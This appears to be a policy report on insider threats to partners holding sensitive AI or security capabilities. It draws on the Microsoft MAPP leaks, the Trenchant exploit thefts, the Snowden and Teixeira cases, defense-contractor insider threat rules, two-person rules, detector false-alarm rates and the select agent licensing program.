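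Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies, according to a Bloomberg report on TechCentral. Four members said they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity, in some cases without being asked. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a finding. The resemblance between the tools is some evidence, but weaker than the markers of 2012, because programmers who exploit the same flaw have to trigger the same condition and may write similar code independently.

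The suspected 2025 leak involved a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated the flaw at a hacking competition in Berlin in May. Microsoft planned to release a patch on July 8, but hackers attacked the day before. Their victims included the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and linked two of them to the state. The Chinese government denied involvement.

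Babu's *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* gives June 24, July 3 and July 7 as the dates on which MAPP members learned of the flaw. Those dates are two weeks, five days and one day before the planned patch, which fits MAPP's three tiers at the time. If a member did leak the details, it was more likely one in the upper two tiers, because the lowest tier had at most a day to pass them on before the attacks began. Microsoft's most trusted members would be the most likely source because they had the most time.

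Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told Reuters that a leak from MAPP was the most likely explanation. He was well placed to judge, but the Initiative had run the Berlin competition, so it had an interest in suspicion falling elsewhere. Someone could also have found the flaw independently after hearing that SharePoint had a weakness, or the details could have leaked from anyone who had handled them since May. Microsoft declined to disclose the status of its investigation, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*.

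| Year | Software | Evidence against MAPP members | Status | Company named by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Windows | A public file with the discoverer's code and Microsoft's markers | Established | DPTech |
| 2021 | Exchange | Similar code, a few days after Microsoft shared its own | Suspected | None |
| 2025 | SharePoint | Timing | Suspected | None |

Of the three cases, the confirmed leak did by far the least damage. The 2012 leak put the file on the open web, where Auriemma and Microsoft could examine it. If a member quietly sends the same file to one hacking group, Microsoft may have little evidence except timing and resemblance.

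### Why Microsoft could not name a person

Microsoft could at best trace a leak to a company. Watermarks, which it considered using in 2021, could not show which engineer had taken a copy from a member's shared server. The records that could show this are on the member's network. Microsoft sees them only if the member hands them over, and a member that leaked on purpose would have good reason to hand over incomplete records.

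An employee who forwards Microsoft's warning to the Chinese government may be following instructions. Chinese regulations issued in 2021 require companies to report software flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, found that China's foreign intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, can see these reports. The Wire China found that 12 of the 19 Chinese members were official "technical support units" of a vulnerability database that the same ministry runs. Ten of those 12 had to submit at least 20 flaws a year. A background check on such an employee would not help, and activity logs would show only normal work.

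It is unclear whether the 48-hour rule covers a flaw that a company learns about from Microsoft. If it does, a company told one day before the patch comes out would not have to report the flaw until after the release, but a company told five days or two weeks before would have to report it while Microsoft's customers are still unprotected.

Microsoft addressed this problem without determining who had leaked. In July 2025, it limited access for members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members now get general information six hours ahead, receive no proof-of-concept code, and cannot join the higher tiers. Microsoft's earlier rules gave every new member 24 hours' notice and did not mention disclosure laws.

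The new limits reduce how much an affected company could leak and how long a leak would have to do harm, whatever its employees intend. They also give honest Chinese companies less time to prepare protections for their customers. The limits don't apply to members elsewhere, so a bribed engineer at an American company in the top tier could still see a flaw well before the patch.

Some critics wanted Microsoft to go further. In an excerpt quoted by Security Conversations, Ben Hawkes of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, argued that the "net balance" of the program favored attackers. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, saw value in Chinese membership because it lets the US see more of what China can do, but he thought Microsoft had done too little to check which members behaved responsibly. Who is right depends partly on how many attacks the early warnings have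 stopped. Members' 30-day reports should give Microsoft some idea of that number, but outsiders do not have it.

### Peter Williams and the Trenchant exploits

The second case is much better documented because it ended in court. Trenchant, a unit of the US defense contractor L3Harris, develops exploits and sells them to the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining one of Trenchant's predecessor companies in 2016. He became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

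By then he had been stealing from the company for more than two years. Between April 2022 and August 2025, Williams took at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The broker agreed to pay him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he received $1.3 million.

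Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* uses court papers to describe how Williams stole and sold the code. Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams copied the code to a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved it to a personal computer, removed anything that identified him or Trenchant, and sent it to the broker, Operation Zero, under the name John Taylor. He signed a separate contract for each tool. The first was worth about $240,000 and another $2 million, and in one case he agreed to provide support for $10,000 a month.

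Williams also had "super user" access, which let him see all the activity, logs and data on the secure network. The air gap kept outsiders away from the code but could not stop a manager from copying it to a portable drive.

In October 2024, the month of Williams's promotion, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components, the first known clue to the leak. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that the FBI alerted the company. The company opened an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee the person conducting it. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, apart from a former employee who had gone online from a device that was supposed to stay offline.

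In February 2025, Williams told a developer by video call that Trenchant was suspending him on suspicion of working for another firm. The company later fired the developer, who learned from colleagues that it suspected him of stealing Chrome browser exploits. He said he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while the developer took the blame, though the court papers don't show whether Williams had directed suspicion toward him.

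The FBI meanwhile ran its own investigation. In June 2025, Williams sold an eighth tool for $500,000. On July 2, he told agents that the thief was most likely someone with access to the secure network who had copied the code to an external device, which was how he had stolen it himself. At a second interview on August 6, agents confronted him with his contracts, receipts for the payments, and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. How the FBI obtained this evidence does not seem to be public.

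Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him in February 2026 to 87 months in prison. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and other property. It later raised his restitution to $11.3 million, as Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on Williams's own estimate of what two of the tools were worth.

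Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products, that Williams had picked those he thought least likely to cause harm, and that nobody could show he knew the Russian government would get them. The argument is not very persuasive, because the broker openly advertised that it sold to the Russian government, and Williams made at least one more sale after discovering that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold.

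Trenchant seems to have limited some employees' access. If the fired developer's account is right, he could not open exploits outside his specialty. Williams could open everything, although a manager rarely needs the working code of every product. Least privilege would have meant limiting his access too. Someone who did not report to him should also have reviewed his downloads, because named accounts and complete logs offer little protection if the person under suspicion supervises the people who read them.

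### Ransomware attacks and a dismissal at CrowdStrike

Two other men prosecuted in 2025 had jobs that depended on clients' trust. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, helping clients recover from attacks. Kevin Martin worked at DigitalMint, where he represented ransomware victims in negotiations with the gangs that had locked their files and demanded payment. In 2023, the two men and an accomplice attacked US companies using BlackCat, ransomware whose developers let others use it for a share of the ransom. A medical device maker in Florida paid them about $1.3 million. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025.

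Neither man needed to steal a secret tool from an employer to do this, so the case is only indirect evidence about leaks. But it shows that a person can hold a real defensive job while carrying out attacks. AI developers would want to approve users such as incident responders, so Goldberg's job title would have supported an application for access.

The last case involves CrowdStrike, one of the largest security companies and a launch partner in Project Glasswing. Microsoft lists it as a MAPP member. In November 2025, a criminal group published screenshots of CrowdStrike's internal systems. CrowdStrike said nobody had broken into its systems. It said it had dismissed an employee the month before for sharing pictures of his screen with outsiders, and had referred the matter to the police. The group told reporters it had agreed to pay the insider $25,000.

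CrowdStrike appears to have found this insider through its own investigation, before the pictures became public. If so, it did better than Trenchant, which needed an outside warning and then investigated the wrong person. The CrowdStrike employee had apparently given away much less, but the hackers' offer suggests how little criminals hope to pay for help inside a security company.

### What vetting, seniority and reputation predicted

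Williams would probably have passed almost any background check. He had served in the air force reserve and helped to evaluate security products for an intelligence agency. Insurance Journal (2025) describes his employer as a "cleared" contractor, meaning that the US government had approved it for classified work. He joined in 2016 and made his first known sale about six years later. He told the court that he had suffered from depression, burnout and money worries. Prosecutors replied that he had earned more than $775,000 in 2024 and wanted a more luxurious life. On either account, a background check when he was hired could not have found the motive.

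Repeated checks might have done better, but the signs were ambiguous. Williams spent over $715,000 on luxury vacations in about three years, which would look alarming for a junior engineer but only extravagant for an executive on his salary. According to an affidavit, Goldberg told the FBI that he had hoped to get out of debt, and a later credit check might have revealed that debt. But most people in debt never extort anyone, so an employer that treated debt as proof of danger would mainly punish honest staff.

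Vetting companies has similar limits. Microsoft bars members that make attack tools, but this rule does not cover their parent companies' investments. According to The Wire China, the parent company of Legendsec, a member, owns 13 percent of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor.

Williams's seniority made him much harder to catch. He could access every product and monitor the logs, and the company let him oversee its search for the thief. The CrowdStrike employee, who is not known to have had comparable power, lost his job before the pictures appeared. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the difference makes sense because organizations usually give senior people more access and less supervision. A developer that approves a partner's executives as low-risk users may therefore be approving the people whose misuse would harm it most.

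A company's reputation did not reveal these problems in advance either. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing. A client could reasonably have trusted both companies. A good record as a contributor is also limited evidence that a company can be trusted. Microsoft named Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, one of MAPP's top contributors, then removed it about a year later after the US imposed export controls on it over national security concerns. The quality of its reports had presumably not changed. Reputation depends on a company's products and its publicly known failures, and Williams's thefts stayed secret for more than two years.

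### What a few cases can show about rates

Security companies employ many thousands of people, and very few of them leak exploits or vulnerability details. That is a fair objection to concluding from Williams's case that exploit developers are generally corrupt. MacSurfer's *Does one bad apple spoil Microsoft's vulnerability sharing program?* made a similar point about companies after the 2012 leak, arguing that one confirmed leak in four years was an impressive record for such valuable information.

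The Williams case shows that an intelligence background, a high salary and an air-gapped network are not enough to keep exploits safe. The cases also show how insiders took material out, such as on a portable drive or in a picture of a screen, and a company can block those routes without knowing how common the problem is.

The list is not enough to calculate a rate. That would require knowing how many people had similar access, and how many insiders were never caught or were dealt with quietly by their employers. It would also require choosing the group before looking at the cases. If Trenchant had 200 employees, one thief would be a rate of 1 in 200, but Trenchant was singled out only because Williams stole from it.

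The leak rate is easier to estimate for MAPP, because its approximate size and age are known. If it averaged 80 members over its first 17 years, its one established leak gives a rate of about 1 per 1,360 member-years. Including the two suspected leaks raises the rate to about 1 per 450. At those rates, a program with 200 partners would have a leak about every seven years or every two years, respectively. Both estimates are rough, since they leave out leaks that nobody suspected, and MAPP's members included companies under legal pressure that partners elsewhere may not face.

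A partner's clean record is also weak evidence that its staff are safe. Suppose a company with 25 users has had no incidents in five years, or 125 user-years. Even if each user's yearly risk were 2.4 percent, the company would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no incidents in that time. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 user-years without an incident, or 1,200 years for a team of 25. A developer that pooled reports from 5,000 users could do it in six years, provided that its partners noticed and reported every incident.

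## Insider threat programs at US defense contractors

The US government already requires private companies that do classified work to report what they learn about risky employees. It oversees more than 12,500 contractor sites approved for this work, and each contractor must run an insider threat program. The program's staff gather what the company knows about its employees, look for signs that someone may misuse classified information, and pass on their findings. The government also vets each company and every employee who will see classified information. An AI developer that wanted to rely less on its partners' judgment could copy much of this system.

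### How the duty reached private companies

In 2010, the army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents. President Barack Obama responded the next year with *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), which required every agency with a classified computer network to put a senior official in charge of protecting it, set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance. The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The task force had a year to write minimum standards and could independently check whether agencies met them. Its current *Insider Threat Guide* (NITTF, 2024) describes monitoring computer users as one part of a program, alongside training employees and giving program staff access to relevant records.

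The order covered contractors who used the government's classified networks, but it did not require them to run their own insider threat programs. The Defense Department added that requirement in May 2016. In *Insider Threat*, DCSA, the agency that inspects contractors, links the change to a 2013 shooting in which a contractor's employee killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. In *Insider Threat Programs*, the lawyer Laura Jehl attributed much of the impetus to large data thefts such as Edward Snowden's. Both concerns help explain why the programs look at employees' behavior as well as their computer use.

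Companies had until November 30, 2016, to adopt a written insider threat plan, and inspectors began checking for one in December. The Department of Defense (2020) later turned its contractor manual into a federal regulation and added reporting duties for every employee with a clearance.

### What a contractor must do

Under the current rules, in the eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, one senior manager at each company is accountable for security and cannot delegate that responsibility. This manager appoints a facility security officer and an insider threat official, who may be the same person. The Defense Security Service's *Industrial Security Letter 2016-02* (2016) requires the insider threat official to be senior enough to manage the program effectively. Seniority matters because the warning signs are scattered across departments. The personnel office may know that an employee is about to lose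 their job, while the computer staff know that the same employee has started copying files, and neither fact means much until someone connects them.

Every cleared employee must take insider threat training before seeing classified information, and again each year. The contractor must also use government-specified controls to detect suspicious activity on its classified computer systems, but this duty does not cover its other computers. If the exploits that Peter Williams stole from Trenchant were unclassified, as his lawyer argued, the rule may not have required the company to monitor the network that held them. Commercial AI models are not normally classified, so a developer that wanted its partners to monitor their users this way would have to require it by contract.

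Under reporting rules also in the eCFR, a contractor must promptly tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage. It must tell its supervising agency about attempts to obtain secrets illegally and about "adverse information" on cleared employees, though not about rumors. If it loses classified information, its final report must name the person mainly responsible, when there is one, and list that person's earlier incidents. The duty to report adverse information continues after an employee leaves, which makes it harder to solve a problem by letting another company hire the person.

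Such reports let people outside the company investigate. That would have been valuable at Trenchant, where Williams oversaw the internal inquiry into his own thefts. But a company can report a problem only after recognizing it, and an insider who runs the program could block a report.

### Clearing the company and clearing the person

The government and the company share the decision about who sees a secret:

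| Decision | Who makes it | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| May this company do classified work? | Government | A real need for its work, an honest business record, limited foreign control, cleared security officials |
| Is this employee eligible for access? | Government | A background investigation and later checks |
| Does this employee need this information? | Company | The employee's task under the contract |

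A company can get a clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. The company may request clearances only for as many employees as it needs and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Each of these employees must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government. If the government withdraws an employee's eligibility, the company must cut off the employee's access immediately.

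Subcontractors need their own clearances, and the main contractor cannot apply on behalf of their staff, so the government knows who a subcontractor's cleared workers are even though it deals mostly with the main contractor. The main contractor must also report any sign that a subcontractor can't protect classified information.

A defense contractor can't give an employee access until the government has cleared that person, whereas an administrator in Anthropic's verification program can add a colleague without waiting for government clearance. The contractor then decides which documents each employee needs, because government investigators can't judge that from day to day. These decisions are a common source of trouble. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit for Congress, counted 1,032 unresolved security weaknesses at contractors in September 2025. About 16 percent concerned decisions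 on access, a category that includes giving people information they have no valid need for and keeping inaccurate records of their access.

### How the government inspects compliance

Contractors must inspect themselves at least once a year. The senior manager must certify the result in writing, and the company must keep the full inspection report for government reviewers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) also conducts its own reviews, some in person and some remotely, usually with notice but sometimes without. It rates each site's security, and a site with serious weaknesses can lose its clearance. Under the eCFR's *§ 2004.24 Insider threat program*, supervising agencies also share what contractors report about insiders, where the law allows, so a warning about someone can carry over when they change employers.

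The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has too few inspectors to review contractor sites as often as intended. Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. According to GAO, DCSA completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025 and oversees more than 12,500 sites, or about one review per site every 2.7 years. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late. A center with 58 staff, 47 of them contractors, handles about 5,000 lower-risk sites. DCSA personnel criticized that center in all 12 focus groups GAO held. Defense officials told GAO they were considering changing how often the agency must review each site.

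Until 2023, DCSA spent a little over $100 million a year overseeing companies and at least $1.2 billion a year vetting people. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because many of the people it vets work for the government. Still, individual vetting appears to become expensive when a program covers a very large workforce.

### Edward Snowden

In 2013, Edward Snowden, who worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents about US surveillance. He had previously been a system administrator there for another contractor, Dell. To keep computers running, administrators often have rights that let them open or copy files they have no reason to read. The government had granted security clearances to Snowden and both of his employers, but these did not prevent the leak.

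Snowden's employers were also badly placed to notice. Contractors' staff at a government site follow the security procedures of the agency that runs it, and Snowden copied files from the NSA's systems. Booz Allen could have known about a dispute at work or a sudden absence, but only the NSA could see what he opened. The 2016 rules would not have closed this gap, because they require a company to monitor only its own classified systems. When a bank gives a contractor's staff access to a restricted model, information about them is divided in the same way, so the two companies need to share what they know.

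Snowden's motive also makes him hard to classify as a malicious insider. He said he wanted the public to know about surveillance he considered illegal. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorized one of the programs he revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The US government charged him with theft and violations of the Espionage Act. Either way, a check for debts, crimes or foreign contacts was unlikely to predict what he did.

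### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira was an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, not a contractor, but his unit relied on the same combination of clearances, need-to-know and reports from colleagues. He maintained computers at Otis Air National Guard Base, a job that gave him access to a top-secret network. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes how he began posting secrets to a Discord chat group, probably as early as February 2022, and how his unit missed several chances to stop him.

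In July or August 2022, somebody noticed Teixeira reading intelligence reports and told his supervisor, but nobody recorded it in writing. On September 15, a colleague saw him copying intelligence onto a sticky note. The unit told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he had shredded it. On October 25, he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer some with what seemed to be top-secret information. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. On January 30, 2023, a colleague saw him looking through intelligence again.

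More senior members of the squadron then learned of three of the four incidents. After some discussion, the unit gave security officials a much milder account and did not include the written records it had by then. The officials did not investigate. The FBI arrested Teixeira on April 13. He later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

The inquiry concluded that three people understood their duty to report and deliberately withheld information. Some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". The inspector general thought a full report from any of the three could have shortened the leak by several months. CBS News reported in *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* that the Air National Guard took action against 15 people.

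Teixeira's colleagues had done the difficult part by identifying the right person four times in about six months, which is better than most monitoring software could do. The Air Force had a central office for combining warnings from security, personnel and medical records, but it needed someone in the unit to send it a report.

Other weaknesses gave Teixeira more to leak. Many members of his unit thought a clearance entitled them to read anything on the network. The unit encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered, although they didn't need the intelligence to maintain the machines. Teixeira's background investigation had also turned up some negative information. The officials who cleared him did not consider it disqualifying, and his unit never received it.

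At night, members of Teixeira's three-person crew could spend hours alone, and nobody monitored what they printed. He reportedly worried that colleagues would catch him copying text at work, so he started taking documents home to photograph, which the unit was even less prepared to detect.

### Lessons from earlier insiders

Snowden's case fit a warning that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had published eight years earlier. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) advised organizations to take extra care with system administrators and other users with broad rights. It also recommended least privilege, strict account management, logging, and separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person controls all of it. The university's computer security center, CERT, kept updating the guide. The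 third edition, from the Software Engineering Institute, listed 16 practices, including closing a dismissed employee's computer access and, new in that edition, preparing a plan for responding to an insider.

Most of this advice sounds obvious, but organizations still don't follow it. To find out why, Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, studied past failures at places such as intelligence agencies, banks and nuclear sites. Their first lesson is that managers should not assume serious insider threats exist only in other organizations. They call this belief "not in my organization" and think it is especially tempting where leaders see their staff as a carefully screened elite. Casinos and diamond mines, by contrast, expect some employees to steal.

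Their main example is Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. In 1984, after she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused because she thought removing them would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Two of the guards, one of them her personal favorite, then killed her. The example is uncomfortable because the officials wanted to treat people as suspects for their religion. Limiting what any one or two guards could do alone would have been a less discriminatory precaution.

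Bunn and Sagan also describe how organizations transfer problem employees instead of dealing with them. US Army Major Nidal Hasan defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues for years, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, and he was already due to move to another base, Fort Hood, where he killed 13 people in 2009. The warning signs were hard to miss, but his superiors, much like Teixeira's, had reasons to stay quiet.

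Inspections can create bad incentives too. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, managers at the security contractor Wackenhut told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards earned outstanding scores, and the company received $2.2 million in bonuses. An AI developer that rewarded partners for clean inspections might learn little from the results unless some of the inspections were unannounced.

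Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which security failed, so their cases can't show how often the same practices succeed. The same limit applies to a Carnegie Mellon study they cite, which found that 97 percent of insiders who committed computer sabotage had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. If 5 percent of harmless employees also worry their coworkers, a workforce of 20,000 would include about 1,000 worrying people, nearly all of them harmless. The figure is a good reason to make reporting easy, but not to treat everyone who is reported as a likely saboteur.

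### The two-person rule

A two-person rule requires a second qualified person to take part in or approve a certain action. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced such a rule for the agency's system administrators. A similar rule for copying code at Trenchant would have required Williams to involve a second person when he copied code to his portable drive, and one for printing would have required the same of Teixeira when he printed documents.

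The two-person rule is powerful because malicious insiders are rare. If 2 of 20,000 users are malicious and the organization pairs people at random, the chance that one malicious user gets the other as a partner is 1 in 19,999. But conspirators choose each other, and Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes at guarded facilities in which insider conspiracies made up about 10 percent of cases. An approver who is a friend, a subordinate or in a hurry may also approve a request without checking it. Williams could have asked a junior employee to approve his copying, so the second person should not depend on the first for a promotion.

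Coercion can also defeat the rule. In 2004, the vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together. Robbers took the families of two managers hostage and forced the men to help them steal £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

The staff time required depends on how much work the rule covers. Suppose each of 20,000 users takes ten sensitive actions a week and a colleague needs six minutes to review each one. The reviews would take 20,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 500 people. If a colleague had to sit beside every user all day, the organization would need 20,000 more people. The rule would also cause delays, which could be serious when a security team is trying to stop an attack at night.

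When a software agent sends hundreds of requests, a partner could require reviewers to approve the initial instruction and any attempt to move a finished exploit elsewhere. Having them approve every request would slow the agent down, and they would soon start approving requests without reading them. But if they approved only the initial instruction, they might miss a harmful step the agent takes later.

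### Why most alarms are false

Monitoring takes less labor than a two-person rule because software does it. But malicious insiders are so rare that even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people.

Suppose 2 of the same 20,000 users are malicious, and a detector flags 90 percent of malicious users and 1 percent of the others. These numbers are illustrative, and real detectors may be much worse. On average, the detector flags 1.8 malicious users and about 200 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags are malicious. If it runs every month and makes new mistakes each time, it produces about 2,400 false alarms a year.

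Investigators who see so many false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Bunn and Sagan describe this happening at Y-12 in 2012, when an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences to a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. The protesters set off several alarms, but the guards did not respond until the three had been hammering on the wall for some time.

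An organization can improve the odds by combining signals. It might investigate only people whom two detectors both flag, such as one for unusual downloads and one for access outside a person's project. It can also monitor a smaller group, such as administrators:

| Method | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, 20,000 users | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
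| Two independent detectors, same users | 1.6 | 2 | 45% |
| Two overlapping detectors, same users | 1.6 | 40 | 4% |
| One detector, 500 administrators, 1 of them malicious | 0.9 | 5 | 15% |

The second row optimistically assumes that the detectors make unrelated mistakes. An engineer with an urgent deadline may set off both by downloading more files and opening another team's project. In the third row, the second detector repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms, and most of the improvement disappears. Combining signals also misses more real insiders, because a careful thief has to evade only one detector.

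Narrowing the group works well if the organization knows which people pose the most risk. Administrators are a sensible choice because each can do more harm than an ordinary user. But the group in the last row excludes 19,500 people, including the other malicious user. A bank could instead focus its monitoring on specific actions, looking closely at anyone who copies a working exploit off its network, whatever their job.

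It also helps to respond to a flag first with a quick check of whether the person had an assignment that explains the activity. At five minutes each, checking 200 flags takes about 17 hours. Opening a formal investigation and suspending an account for each flag could take months of work and lose the company the goodwill of many honest employees.

Monitoring may prevent misuse even when its alarms are poor, because people who expect to be caught may not try. The calculation leaves out this benefit because it cannot count people who decide against stealing. Deterrence does little to prevent carelessness, and a person whose family is in danger may have no choice. Deterrence also depends on employees believing that somebody will act on an alarm. Teixeira's superiors told him to stop more than once, and he may have concluded from the lack of serious consequences that he could continue.

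### Whether the programs work

There seems to be no published comparison of leaks at contractors before and after the 2016 rules. Martin and Mercer say personnel security relies heavily on customs and processes that have only limited evidence behind them. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, reports progress in understanding and reducing some types of insider threat but also significant gaps, and warns against relying on technology alone.

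The government mostly measures whether contractors follow the rules. GAO reports that DCSA recorded 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025, most of them reported by the contractors themselves. Many were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. This is decent evidence that contractors report accidents, but it doesn't show that they detect deliberate theft. A rise in the number could mean either worse security or more honest reporting. DCSA now plans to assess how mature each contractor's program is, as well as whether it meets the minimum requirements, but a mature program could still miss a rare insider.

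The strongest objection to expanding such programs is that they could make employees resentful and less willing to help. Bunn and Sagan argue that disgruntled employees are more likely to become insider threats and less likely to report suspicious behavior. In the Carnegie Mellon sabotage study, 92 percent of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. The study doesn't show that monitoring causes sabotage, since those employees may not have been angry about monitoring, but it suggests that a program that often accuses innocent people could create some of the risk it is meant to detect. Bunn and Sagan recommend providing effective complaint procedures, having managers treat employees better, and removing pointless security rules.

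As the fear of overreaction in Teixeira's unit suggests, people will report less if every report can end a colleague's career. The contractor rules partly address this by requiring a graduated scale of discipline, so a first careless mistake need not lead to dismissal.

Insider threat programs can put whistleblowers at risk despite rules meant to protect them. Executive Order 13587 forbids agencies from using its insider threat programs to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The contractor rules also require companies to tell staff about government hotlines where they can report security problems without fear of reprisal. But a software alert about unusual downloads does not show whether an employee is collecting evidence for an inspector general or for a foreign government. A manager could also punish a critic by submitting a damaging report, and the ban on reporting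 rumors offers little protection if the accusation is true but trivial.

In 2013, employees of intelligence contractors had weaker legal protection against retaliation than government staff, and Congress strengthened it only in 2018. It is hard to know whether better protection would have persuaded Snowden to use official channels. For an employee still deciding whether to use those channels, complaining about managers is much riskier if those managers are the only people who read the monitoring records.

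## Licensing people and laboratories to hold dangerous pathogens

It is a crime in the US to possess anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus without federal approval, so laboratories that want to keep them must accept government vetting, whereas defense contractors accept it to get classified work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses work with "select agents", the germs and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The program approves both the organization and every person with access, so it is a useful precedent for approving the users of a dangerous AI model individually.

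The Federal Select Agent Program is small, with 230 registered organizations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024, according to its latest annual report (2025). Universities make up 36 percent of the organizations, and state and local government laboratories make up 29 percent.

### From application to access

To apply, a laboratory describes its facilities, the agents it wants, the work it plans and where it will do the work. It also lists everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate. Under the rules in the eCFR, the certificate lasts at most three years and covers one location, specific agents and specific activities. The laboratory needs permission before it changes any of these. The program approved 960 such changes in 2024, and more than half of them revised the stated aims of existing work.

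New laboratories can wait a long time. The program approved seven in 2024, of which one had applied in 2019.

Each person on the list must pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches electronic records for anything that makes the applicant a "restricted person". The law bars fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, and anyone convicted of or under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison. It also bars people who were dishonorably discharged from the military, people who have been committed to a mental institution, and most nationals of countries that the US lists as supporters of terrorism. The government may refuse anyone it reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years.

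In 2024, the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, and the program granted 4,210 approvals, about 234 for each refusal. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions and three used illegal drugs. None of these grounds is strong evidence that a person wants to spread disease. Four people appealed, and all lost. The yearly number of refusals has stayed between 10 and 30 since 2015. The check probably also discourages some people from applying, but their number is unknown.

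Under the rules, anyone who could get hold of an agent has access to it, even if they never touch it, so someone who holds a key to the freezer needs approval. Cleaners and repair workers can enter without approval, but an approved person must escort them continuously wherever they might reach an agent. Approved people may not share keycards or passwords.

Each laboratory also names a responsible official, whom the FBI checks too. This official must have the authority to act for the organization, be physically present on site, and make sure that someone inspects every registered room each year. When a person's access ends, the official must immediately tell the government and give the reason. An approved scientist can use the same FBI check to work as a guest at another laboratory. If the home laboratory then ends the scientist's access, its official must immediately tell the host's official.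 This rule addresses delays like that of a bank that learns on Monday that a contractor dismissed an employee on Friday.

### Inventories and inspections

A laboratory must record who enters the rooms where it keeps select agents, and when. It must also record who takes a container out of storage, who returns it and what the agent is for. It tracks toxins, which cannot reproduce, by quantity, in units such as milligrams. It tracks germs in long-term storage by number of containers, because a few cells are enough to grow more. Taking a trace from a vial would not change that number.

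The laboratory must audit its stored agents when it moves a collection, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. Government inspectors may arrive without notice. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, about 0.85 per registered organization, more than twice the rate at which the Defense Department reviews contractor sites.

Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts that year. One of the missing items was later found. The program attributes the other eight losses to record-keeping errors, such as using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. This is probably right, but a stolen vial would also first appear as an inventory mismatch. One further notice to the FBI that year concerned a former employee connected with a loss.

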